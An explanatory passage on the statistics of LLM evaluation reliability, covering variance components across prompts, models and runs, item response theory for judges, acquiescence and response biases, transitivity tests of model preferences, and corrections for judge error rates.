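A judge that is one point too harsh on everything is still useful for ranking essays, but not for deciding which ones pass. The theory therefore has two coefficients, which both extend the reliability formula given earlier:

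relative coefficient = true variance / (true variance + variance that changes the ranking)

absolute coefficient = true variance / (true variance + all error variance)

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through both with simulated data. Three models grade, on a scale from 0 to 5, 120 language learners' requests for a deadline extension. Each model uses four prompt wordings, with five runs of each combination. The components are as follows.

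| Source | Variance | Effect on the grades |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 1.089 | Real differences |
| Request × wording | 0.052 | Changes the ranking |
| Request × model | 0.154 | Changes the ranking |
| Request × wording × model | 0.072 | Changes the ranking |
| Run and remainder | 0.108 | Changes the ranking |
| Wording | 0.053 | Shifts every grade |
| Model | 0.077 | Shifts every grade |
| Wording × model | 0.009 | Shifts every grade |

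For a single call, the components that change the ranking add up to 0.386, so the relative coefficient is 1.089 / 1.475, or 0.74. The shared shifts add 0.139 to the denominator, so the absolute coefficient is 0.67.

Most studies would have reported the agreement between runs when one model repeats its grades under one wording. That figure is much higher, typically 0.93. This check counts all three interactions involving the request as real differences because they recur in every run, which gives (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / 1.475 = 0.93.

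Researchers can also use the components to predict how well other designs would work before running them. Five runs of one wording and model would raise the relative coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78. Four calls spread over two wordings and two models would raise it to 0.88. Four wordings and three models, with one run of each combination, would give 0.93, or 0.98 if the researcher cares only about the verdict of these three models and not about what other capable models would decide. Kishore invented the components, so they are not evidence of how large each effect is in real models.

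### How much of the variation comes from wording?

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured the wording's share for eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They altered the questions in existing benchmarks with typing errors, extra spaces, added context and paraphrases, and recorded whether each answer was right. An audit found that 99.8% of the alterations it covered preserved all the crucial information. If p_i is the share of versions of question i that a model answers correctly, then

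item variance = variance of p_i across questions

prompt variance = average of p_i(1 − p_i)

brittleness = prompt variance / (item variance + prompt variance)

Suppose two models both score 75%. The first answers the same three quarters of the questions correctly in every version, so its item variance is 0.1875 and its prompt variance and brittleness are both 0. The second answers each question correctly in three quarters of that question's versions, so its item variance is 0, its prompt variance is 0.1875, and its brittleness is 1.

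Prompt variance made up about half of the total variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models. Even one kind of alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Typing and spacing errors generally lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did. Across six benchmarks, the worst such error lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for the worst paraphrase. For GPT-5, the figures were 9.3 and 5.7 points.

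A full split would have a third part for run-to-run variation, but Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so any sampling noise counts as prompt variance. A model that guessed at random would have a brittleness near 1 even if the wording had no effect on its answers. The researchers therefore treat their prompt shares as upper limits. The split also combines main effects with interactions. If typing errors make every question harder, the formula combines that consistent loss of accuracy with flips that go both ways.

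On MMLU's general knowledge questions, Romanou and colleagues attributed more than half of the variance to their alterations, but Messing attributed 2.7% to three wording components combined. Messing also found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

Part of the gap arises because Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers, while Messing split the variance of a model's average over 200 questions, where flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. The choice of wordings mattered even more. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of the replies to it were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. That share is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports which wordings were included.

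The choice of judge can affect scores far more than the wording. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording's main effect was under 0.5%, although its interaction with the judge added 12.4%. Messing calculated that using three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. Adding two more wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5% and raise the cost to 120 times that of the single judge and wording.

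*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) applied the theory to errors instead of scores. Sixteen models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. Hardy and Kim compared each rating with an estimate of how much the teacher's students had learned, then split the variance of the squared differences by source. The choice of model accounted for 7%, the choice of prompt for 2%, and the combination of the two for another 2%. Much more of the variance came from how particular models rated particular transcripts, with 19% depending on the model, transcript and aspect of teaching together, and 14% on the model, prompt and transcript together.

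Switching to a generally better model or prompt would therefore remove little of this variation. But the estimate for prompts is very uncertain, with an interval from 0% to 58%.

### Item response theory

Generalizability theory treats the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Item response theory, which also comes from educational testing, drops this assumption. It supposes that each item has a hidden quality and that the judge has a threshold for each rating. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a version called the graded response model:

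P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the item's quality, β_k is the threshold for a rating of k, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes between levels of quality. Each wording has its own α and β, while θ stays the same. For an item of quality 1, with α = 2 and a threshold of 0.5 for a rating of 4, the chance of getting at least a 4 is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If another wording raises the threshold to 1.5, the chance falls to 27%. In the model, this drop is an effect of the wording, so the estimate of the item's quality doesn't change.

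Choi and colleagues tested seven judges at a temperature of 0 with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. To measure prompt consistency, they grouped the items by rating and calculated how much the estimated quality varied within the groups for each prompt version. They then divided the standard deviation of this spread across the four versions by its mean, and they accept values below 0.1. They also calculated marginal reliability, the share of variance in the quality estimates that reflects real differences instead of uncertainty, and they look for at least 0.7.

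No judge passed on every task. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o had a prompt consistency figure of 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini had one of 0.60. A judge can also be highly reliable and still be very sensitive to wording. This contrast was sharpest in judging images, where Gemini 2.5 Flash had reliabilities of 0.92 to 0.94 but prompt consistency figures of 1.00 to 1.32.

The consistency figure can also miss a simple bias. If a new wording raised every rating by a point, turning a judge's 2s, 3s and 4s into 3s, 4s and 5s, the same items would still be grouped together and the spread within the groups would not change.

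Choi and colleagues interpret a low marginal reliability as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that this reliability also depends on how much the items differ in quality. Some of Choi and colleagues' results support Zhu's objection. GPT-4o's reliability in judging how natural a dialogue sounded was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a dialogue was understandable, a yes-or-no question, which suggests that the task or the scale caused the low values.

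### A coefficient that describes the answers

Zhu's main target is classical test theory, the older approach that puts every source of error into a single term. One of its standard coefficients, KR-20, measures whether the parts of a test agree with each other. For a checklist with K points,

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

where p_j is the share of answers that get credit for point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. It is attractive because it needs only one round of grading and no correct verdicts.

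In the set of science answers described earlier, Zhu knew which of the ten points each answer contained. With the correct verdicts, the sum in the formula is about 2.47 and the variance of the totals is about 4.67, so KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 0.53), or 0.52. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, and its verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for the correct ones. The 0.52 therefore can't be read as the judge's reliability, because a perfect judge would get almost the same value.

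The close match is partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. But the errors were clustered, with 46 of the 85 in three of the 13 questions. Errors that recur within an answer can look like real differences between answers. In Zhu's simulations, a judge that was wrong 10% of the time had a KR-20 of 0.451 on one set of answers, and a judge that was wrong 20% of the time had 0.457 on a more varied set.

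KR-20 has no facet for the judge, so it cannot separate variation due to the judge from variation due to the material. A researcher can also calculate KR-20 on the correct verdicts to see what coefficient a perfect judge would get, or vary the wording of the instructions and estimate the variation due to wording directly.

Even with varied wordings, a coefficient still depends on how much the material varies, so the components should appear alongside it.

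### More questions for the same judge

Benchmarks that use a model as judge usually compare AI systems, so the object of measurement is the system. A judge that is harsh to every system does no harm to the comparison, but one that favours a particular system does. Anand calls this the system-by-judge interaction. It recurs on every question, so adding questions doesn't reduce it. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the relative coefficient can rise only to

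ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

Anand estimated the components from 350,000 judgments. Nine judges, including a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, scored the answers from 0 to 5. The table compares the ceilings for all nine with those for the six current models.

| Source of questions | All nine judges | Six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
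| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

A common minimum for reliability is 0.8. With all nine judges in the pool, all three ceilings are below 0.8, so a single judge drawn from the pool would not reach the minimum however many questions it graded. With the pool limited to current judges, only the MT-Bench ceiling is below 0.8, and only slightly.

The MT-Bench figure of 0.600 means that the system-by-judge variance is two thirds of the system variance. Adding questions would not remove the variation between judges, but averaging three judges would divide the system-by-judge variance by three and raise the ceiling to 1 / (1 + 0.22), or 0.82. That ceiling assumes unlimited questions. Anand calculated that with 30 questions it would take 25 judges to reach 0.8, because adding judges does not remove the variation between questions.

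How the judges are asked can matter more than the number of judges or questions. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers on matched material, the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to three. Asking which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, so one judge was enough, although this test covered only 11 systems.

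However, pairwise comparison brought back position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement reported in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, so a study that always put the new system first could report an improvement of typical size where none existed and still appear to have excellent reliability.

### Reliable and wrong

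All these coefficients compare variances, so a bias that affects every score equally cannot lower them. For example, if a judge adds half a point to every essay under every wording and in every run, the variances stay the same.

A bias that differs between items can even raise a coefficient. Kishore built one into the simulated data by making the models, but not the human graders, reward longer requests. The average grade over four wordings and three models had a relative coefficient of 0.93, and it had a correlation of 0.88 and almost the same mean as the average human grade. Yet for every 9.5 extra words, the models' grades rose by 0.23 points relative to the human grades. The longer requests gained under every wording and from every model, so the analysis counted the gain as a real difference between requests. This partly explains why the true variance was 1.089 for the models and only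 0.871 for the human graders. Kishore could find the bias only by comparing the two sets of grades and checking whether the gap depended on length.

Questionnaires have a similar problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes models that agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A general tendency to agree, or to choose the socially desirable answer, makes answers to different questions correlate. This raises internal consistency, which KR-20 measures, even if the model has no trait for the questionnaire to detect.

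The models in Hardy and Kim's study appear to have shared a bias. Their ratings of the lessons correlated more strongly with each other than with the ratings of trained human observers. When Hardy and Kim kept only the cases in which three models agreed, the ratings often became a worse guide to how much the students had learned.

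## Checking answers against each other

Researchers can look for bias without knowing the right answers if they ask questions whose answers constrain each other. Anyone who thinks a claim is true should reject its opposite, and anyone who prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. These checks can catch some biases that repeating a prompt misses, such as a habit of agreeing with everything.

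### Agreeing with a claim and its opposite

Suppose a model agrees with a claim in 80% of trials and with the opposite claim in 60%, so that it rejects the opposite in 40%. Then

content lean = (0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.60

excess agreement = 0.80 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.40

The content lean is how often the model's answers support the claim, averaged over both versions. The excess is zero for a consistent model, because its two agreement rates add up to 1. It is 1 for a model that agrees with everything and −1 for one that rejects everything. A model that answers by coin toss also has an excess of zero and a content lean of 0.50.

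The arithmetic is the same as for swapping two texts, with "yes" in place of the first slot, except that the excess is twice the pull. Both calculations assume that the habit adds a fixed number of percentage points. Averaging the log-odds instead gives a content lean of 0.62.

The two claims have to be exact opposites, so that if one is false, the other must be true. "Taxes are too high" and "taxes are too low" can both be false, so a model that rejects both may be consistently judging that taxes are about right. Agreeing with both is still a contradiction, because they cannot both be true.

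### Moral leans and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) uses reversed questions to compare the moral judgments of people with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the method with someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether to leave the call and help, and the other asks whether to stay on the call rather than help. Both versions offer the same two actions, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

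In a part of their study with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

The models also leaned towards inaction in moral choices. They chose to help others about half the time when helping required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. By the formulas above, their lean towards helping was about 0.75, and their lean towards inaction raised or lowered this by about 25 percentage points. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

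### A second look at a bias towards "no"

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, described earlier, also concluded that models lean towards "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. It used questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence is a definition. A neutral version offered two options, A and B. Other versions turned option A into a question beginning "Do you agree that" or "Do you disagree that".

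The paper measured the bias by comparing the number of "no" answers to each version with the number of B answers to the neutral version. But "no" means A when the question is "Do you disagree?", so the comparison mixes a change of word with a change of verdict. The paper's counts for 3,394 English questions let us calculate excess agreement directly. The table gives rounded percentages.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Excess agreement |
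|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 59 | 26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42 | 78 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75 | 53 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 92 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 57 | −2 |

Across these two versions, four of the five models said "yes" too often, and GPT-4o was almost perfectly balanced. Some of the excess could come from models overlooking the "dis" in "disagree". That mistake can't explain the result for Llama 3.3 70B, because the model would then have said "yes" to both questions about 38% of the time.

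All five models chose option B more often in both of these versions than in the neutral one. The neutral version listed option A first, so a bias toward the first option listed may have contributed to the difference.

### What reversing a yes-or-no question can hide

In a yes-or-no question, the word "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict, and it usually comes first. Huang separated the effects of word, verdict and position by asking ten models whether they approved of or opposed an action, putting "yes" first in half the prompts and "no" first in the rest. Huang then repeated the questions with neutral labels, such as A and B.

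With reasoning off and "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on the scale used for excess agreement, meaning it answered "no" to nearly everything. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. When the labels were A and B, its bias towards the affirmative verdict was 0.04, which chance could explain. The model was therefore biased against the word "yes" and the first position, rather than against affirming in general. Some of its answers were unreadable, so the exact sizes of these effects are less certain.

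GPT-5.6-Luna's excess was only −0.08 on the ordinary reversed questions, but with A and B as labels the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. If preferences for verdicts and for words simply add, an aversion to the word "yes" must have offset the affirmative preference in the ordinary format. An excess of zero can therefore result from two opposite biases.

A test made up of easy claims could find no excess even in a model with a strong habit. When a model strongly favored one verdict on a dilemma, it gave that verdict in both versions, and its habits showed mainly in dilemmas where it was nearly undecided.

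### Reversed items in questionnaires

Personality questionnaires often include reversed items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" in a test of neuroticism. If F is a respondent's average answer to the forward items, R the average answer to the reversed ones, and m the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on the forward items and 3.5 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 3.25 and a response bias of 0.75. A researcher who used only the forward items would record a neuroticism score of 4.

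Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. F and R should be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in response bias. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and 0.68 in models. The share of the differences due to response bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation, so it was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits tested, the share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

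Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the bias. The percentages also depend on how much the models' traits differ. If all 56 models had the same personality, response bias would explain every difference between them, even if the bias were small. But the models' bias was also larger than people's in absolute terms. Over a wider set of tests, it averaged 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

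A response bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Reversed items expose this because, once the researcher reverses their scoring, the same bias pushes their scores away from those of the other items. Across 29 tests of personality and risk-taking, the correlation between a test's share of reversed items and how well its items agreed was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On tests with few or no reversed items, models scored 0.85 to 0.96 on a common reliability coefficient, which researchers would normally consider good. On balanced tests, where half the items are reversed, the items' agreement fell to around zero.

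### Cycles

A transitivity check compares three judgments instead of two. Three items form three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of choices. Two of the eight are cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, or the reverse. A model that chooses at random, with equal odds, in each pair will therefore produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average.

A cycle rate well below 25% rules out pure guessing, but it doesn't show that the model is judging content. If a researcher always lists the items in alphabetical order, a model that always picks the first item will rank them alphabetically, with no cycles. The same model will produce cycles in about a quarter of triples if the researcher randomises the order separately for each pair.

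A high rate of cycles also doesn't show that a model has no preferences. Suppose a model ranks x above y above z, but follows this ranking in only 60% of its answers to each pair. If it answers once per pair, its answers will form a cycle 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6), close to the 25% expected from guessing. If it follows the ranking 90% of the time, the rate is 9%. Researchers therefore learn more by repeating each comparison and estimating how often the model picks each option.

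### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Let p_xy be the probability that a model chooses x over y, and suppose that p_xy and p_yz are both at least 0.5. Weak stochastic transitivity requires

p_xz ≥ 0.5

Strong stochastic transitivity requires

p_xz ≥ the larger of p_xy and p_yz

If a model prefers x to y and y to z, strong transitivity also requires its preference for x over z to be at least as clear as each of the other two preferences.

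| p_xy | p_yz | p_xz | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Holds | Holds |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Holds | Fails |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Fails | Fails |

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether people's choices between gambles satisfied weak transitivity. Each gamble in a series offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some people chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose odds were nearly equal, but chose the better odds when comparing the first and last. These choices formed a systematic cycle with an understandable cause, so cycles are not necessarily noise.

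### One ranking with errors or several rankings

Failures of weak transitivity can also arise without any cyclic preference. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two of the three rankings place x over y, two place y over z, and two place z over x, so the model makes each of these choices with probability two thirds. The averages form a cycle although every ranking is transitive. In elections, this is called Condorcet's voting paradox.

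Under a fixed preference with errors, by contrast, the model has a single ranking and sometimes departs from it by mistake. If it makes mistakes less than half the time on each pair, weak transitivity holds.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that researchers should test human choices against mixtures of rankings, because people can change their minds without ever holding a cyclic preference. They found that people's choices between gambles like Tversky's largely fitted such mixtures. For three items, a mixture of rankings must satisfy

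p_xy + p_yz − p_xz ≤ 1

and the same inequality for every other arrangement of x, y and z. Probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5 satisfy weak transitivity but break this rule. Under every ranking in the mixture, x would beat y and y would beat z, so x would have to beat z every time.

Michael Birnbaum objected that choice probabilities for separate pairs can hide cyclic preferences. A person who preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x in two thirds of sessions, and had the opposite preferences in the rest, would produce the same probabilities as the three rankings above but would never hold a transitive ranking. A researcher can distinguish this person from one who switches among the three rankings only by looking at which answers occur together in the same session.

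This is harder with language models, because researchers usually ask about each pair in a separate call, so the answers don't share a session in which the model could be using one ranking. Researchers could ask about all the pairs in one conversation, but the model would then see its earlier answers and might adjust later ones to match.

### Do language models hold several rankings?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested whether a single ranking could explain the choices of seven open models. In each of four tasks, each model compared every pair from a set of 50 items. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The study used four versions of the prompt and showed each pair in both orders.

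One study measured how far a model's choices fell short of strong transitivity. This condition requires that if the model chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, it chooses x over z with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two. If the model chooses x over y with probability 0.70, y over z with probability 0.80, and x over z with probability 0.75, the shortfall is 0.05, because the last probability should be at least 0.80. The study averaged the shortfall over all triples, then simulated choices from a single ranking with random errors to see how large a shortfall chance would produce.

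The observed shortfall was larger than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess over chance varied widely. Within single prompts and orders, the typical excess was 0.092 for OLMo 3 in the car dilemmas but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, which is too small to matter in practice.

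The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, in which each comparison the model makes follows one of the rankings, chosen at random, with some error. They tested the mixture by hiding all the answers for a fifth of the pairs and predicting them from the rest. It usually predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

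Some of the rankings looked like moral outlooks. In human answers to the car dilemmas, the ranking with the most weight (59%) favored children and pregnant women, and another (26%) favored people of high status. On factual questions, having several rankings is more likely a sign of confusion. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in population among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

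The mixture didn't account for all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, although according to the earlier test, a single ranking with errors could not explain the choices. Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas are one example.

### When noise differs between options

A flaw in the test may explain some of these cases. The paper states that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. In these models, each option has an average value plus random variation, and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher value at that moment. The claim is true when the variation is independent and equally large for every option, as the paper assumes. The probability of choosing one option over another then depends only on the gap between their average values. Among three options, the gap between the best and the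 worst is at least as large as the gap between either of them and the middle option, so the preference for the best over the worst is at least as strong as the other two preferences.

It can fail when some options vary more than others. If the variation follows independent normal curves,

p_xy = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where μ is an option's average value, σ is its spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. Suppose three options have averages of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 10.

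| Comparison | Gap in average value | Combined spread | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over second | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Second over third | 1 | 10.0 | 0.54 |
| First over third | 2 | 10.0 | 0.58 |

Strong transitivity requires the last probability to be about 1.00, but it is only 0.58. The model still has a single ranking with fixed averages, but the value of the third option is so uncertain that every comparison with it is close to a coin toss.

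Noise plausibly differs from item to item in these tasks. For example, a model's estimate of one isotope's half-life may be much more precise than its estimate of another's. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities with a separate spread for each outcome, so violations of strong transitivity don't rule out their model. The September study compared its mixture only with single rankings that had the same noise for every item. Comparing the mixture with a single ranking that has a separate spread for each item would show how much of its advantage remains.

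Violations of weak transitivity are stronger evidence. With independent normal variation, the option with the higher average wins more than half the time, even if the spreads differ. If the cycle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman reflects reliable majorities, such variation cannot explain it.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that drawing a single token is mathematically the same as adding equally large random variation to each token's score and picking the highest. That would guarantee strong transitivity if an item kept the same score in every comparison. But the model calculates new scores for each prompt, so an item's score can change with the item beside it. When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning adds further variation, which may be larger for some items than for others.

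### Ranking moral violations

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used weak transitivity and avoided sampling noise. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying answers in an exam, and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions covered violations of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and avoiding physical harm, at six levels of severity.

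Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers switched reasoning off and read the probability of each answer directly from the first token. Five language models, six levels and two presentation orders gave 60 sets of 21 probabilities, which the researchers tested against three models of choice.

| Model of choice | Requirement | Sets that fit, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, loosely followed | The higher-ranked violation has a probability of at least 0.5 in every pair | 36 |
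| One ranking, firmly followed | The same, with a probability of at least 0.9 | 8 |
| Mixture of rankings | Some mixture reproduces all 21 probabilities | 13 |

The 36 sets are far more than guessing would produce, because only 0.24% of the possible sets of choices between seven items are free of cycles. But the models seldom followed a ranking firmly, and GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets in which a model did. The tests are also strict, since a single pair at 0.49 instead of 0.51 can make a whole set fail.

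Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, causing physical harm went from the most serious violation to the second least serious. Wasson and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that most of the models lack a stable moral ranking.

Position bias may also explain some of the failures. Suppose a model scores x at 0, y at 4 and z at 8, and adds 5 points to whichever item comes first. If x always comes before y and z, and y before z, the model picks x over y (5 to 4), y over z (9 to 8) and z over x (8 to 5). These choices form a cycle even though the model's underlying scores never change. With the order reversed, it picks z over both others and y over x, which is a consistent ranking. Keeping the presentation order fixed, as the September study did in one of its checks, therefore doesn't prevent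 position bias from creating cycles.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all six levels of severity and both orders, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture although none of its 12 individual sets did. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact, which can happen because averaging can create a fit to a mixture but never destroy one. However, averaging over orders can also remove position bias and recover a real ranking, while averaging over levels combines judgments about different events and can create a ranking that the model never used for any of them. Averaging over orders alone, within each level, would show how much each kind of averaging contributed.

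In the September study, a mixture of rankings usually predicted choices better than a single ranking, but 47 of the 60 sets in the November study did not fit any mixture. The September study pooled both orders and several wordings before fitting its mixture, which makes a fit easier. The studies also used different tasks and models, so neither result settles whether models in general switch between rankings.

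### A consistent judge with the wrong rule

A judge can pass a transitivity test and still be biased. Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investments with different returns and risks, and the models' rankings were transitive or very nearly so. But moving an option to another place in the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse could also change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two.

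A judge that always prefers the longer text passes every transitivity test. If x is longer than y and y is longer than z, then x is longer than z, so the judge has a cycle rate of zero and satisfies both weak and strong transitivity. It also makes the same choice whichever text comes first, and it can consistently pick the shorter text when asked which is worse. To find the bias, a researcher would have to pad one of the texts without improving it and see whether the verdict changes.

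## How noise can look like bias and bias like noise

Splitting an answer into reference point, bias and noise assumes that the noise averages to zero. When a model can only answer yes or no, or pick a number from 1 to 5, random errors can still shift the average, and collecting more answers doesn't remove the shift. Biases in opposite directions can also look like noise.

### Random errors on a bounded scale

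Suppose a model approves of 90% of a set of actions, but random slips reverse 10% of its answers. Out of 100 answers, 9 of the 90 approvals become rejections and 1 of the 10 rejections becomes an approval, so the measured rate is 82%. The slips hit approvals and rejections at the same rate, but there are nine times as many approvals to lose. If P is the true rate and d is the share of answers reversed,

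measured rate = P + d − 2dP

| True rate | Measured, 10% reversed | Measured, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The fall from 0.90 to 0.82 is a bias, and only the scatter around 0.82 is noise. Two models that both approve of 90% of the actions can score 0.82 and 0.66 if one makes random errors more often, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they hold different views.

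Random errors can also look like bias at the ends of a rating scale. Suppose a judge using a 1-to-5 scale rates a point too high in 20% of trials and a point too low in another 20%. An essay that deserves a 3 still averages 3. But an essay that deserves a 5 averages 4.8 because it can't be rated any higher, and one that deserves a 1 averages 1.2 because it can't be rated any lower.

### Noise or caution?

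The formula comes from a dispute about human judgment. People's probability estimates tend to stay away from 0 and 1, and psychologists had attributed this and similar errors to mental shortcuts. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) showed that people would make the same errors if they counted remembered events correctly but misread some of them at random. If four outcomes are equally likely and people misread 10% of events, each estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.30, so the four add up to 1.20.

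To test this, Costello and Watts looked for sums in which the noise should cancel. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Misreading adds the same d to all four terms, but two of them are subtracted, so the errors cancel and the sum should still average zero. In two experiments, the sum calculated from people's estimates averaged very close to zero, even though the individual estimates were biased.

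Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. But it doesn't prove that noise is the cause. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would also get a sum of zero. *The Bayesian Sampler* offers a subtler rival, in which a judge considers N examples and mixes the result with a prior expectation centred on 0.5, whose strength is β:

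average judgment = (N × P + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, a true probability of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and 0.50 stays at 0.50. A 10% rate of random misreading produces the same averages at every value of P, so averages alone can't separate random misreading from consistent caution. Zhu and Griffiths favoured caution as the explanation on theoretical grounds, but accepted that the models' answers did not clearly distinguish the two.

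### Unequal error rates

A judge may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose half of a set of solutions are right, and the judge rejects 15% of the right ones and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions it accepts 42.5 right ones and 2.5 wrong ones, so the measured share is 0.45 and the judge appears to lean towards rejection. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that such errors pull every measured share towards a balance point:

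balance point = false acceptance rate / (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate)

The balance point here is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. The judge would overstate a weak model's accuracy, measuring a true 0.10 as 0.13, and understate a strong model's, measuring a true 0.90 as 0.77. When the two error rates are equal, the balance point is 0.50, as in the table above.

If the researcher knows the error rates, they can undo the shift:

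true share = (measured share − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

This gives (0.45 − 0.05) / 0.80, or 0.50. The rates have to come from answers that people have also graded. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 such answers to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to GPT-5.4, which judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the others, so the balance point, where false matches and missed matches cancel out, is a true match rate of about 20%. Pairs of AI reviewers had a measured match rate of around 20%, and the correction changed it by less than a percentage point. Pairs that included a human had measured rates of only 5% to 8%. A measured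 rate of 6% corrects to 3.3%, so the judge's errors would account for nearly half of the measured rate.

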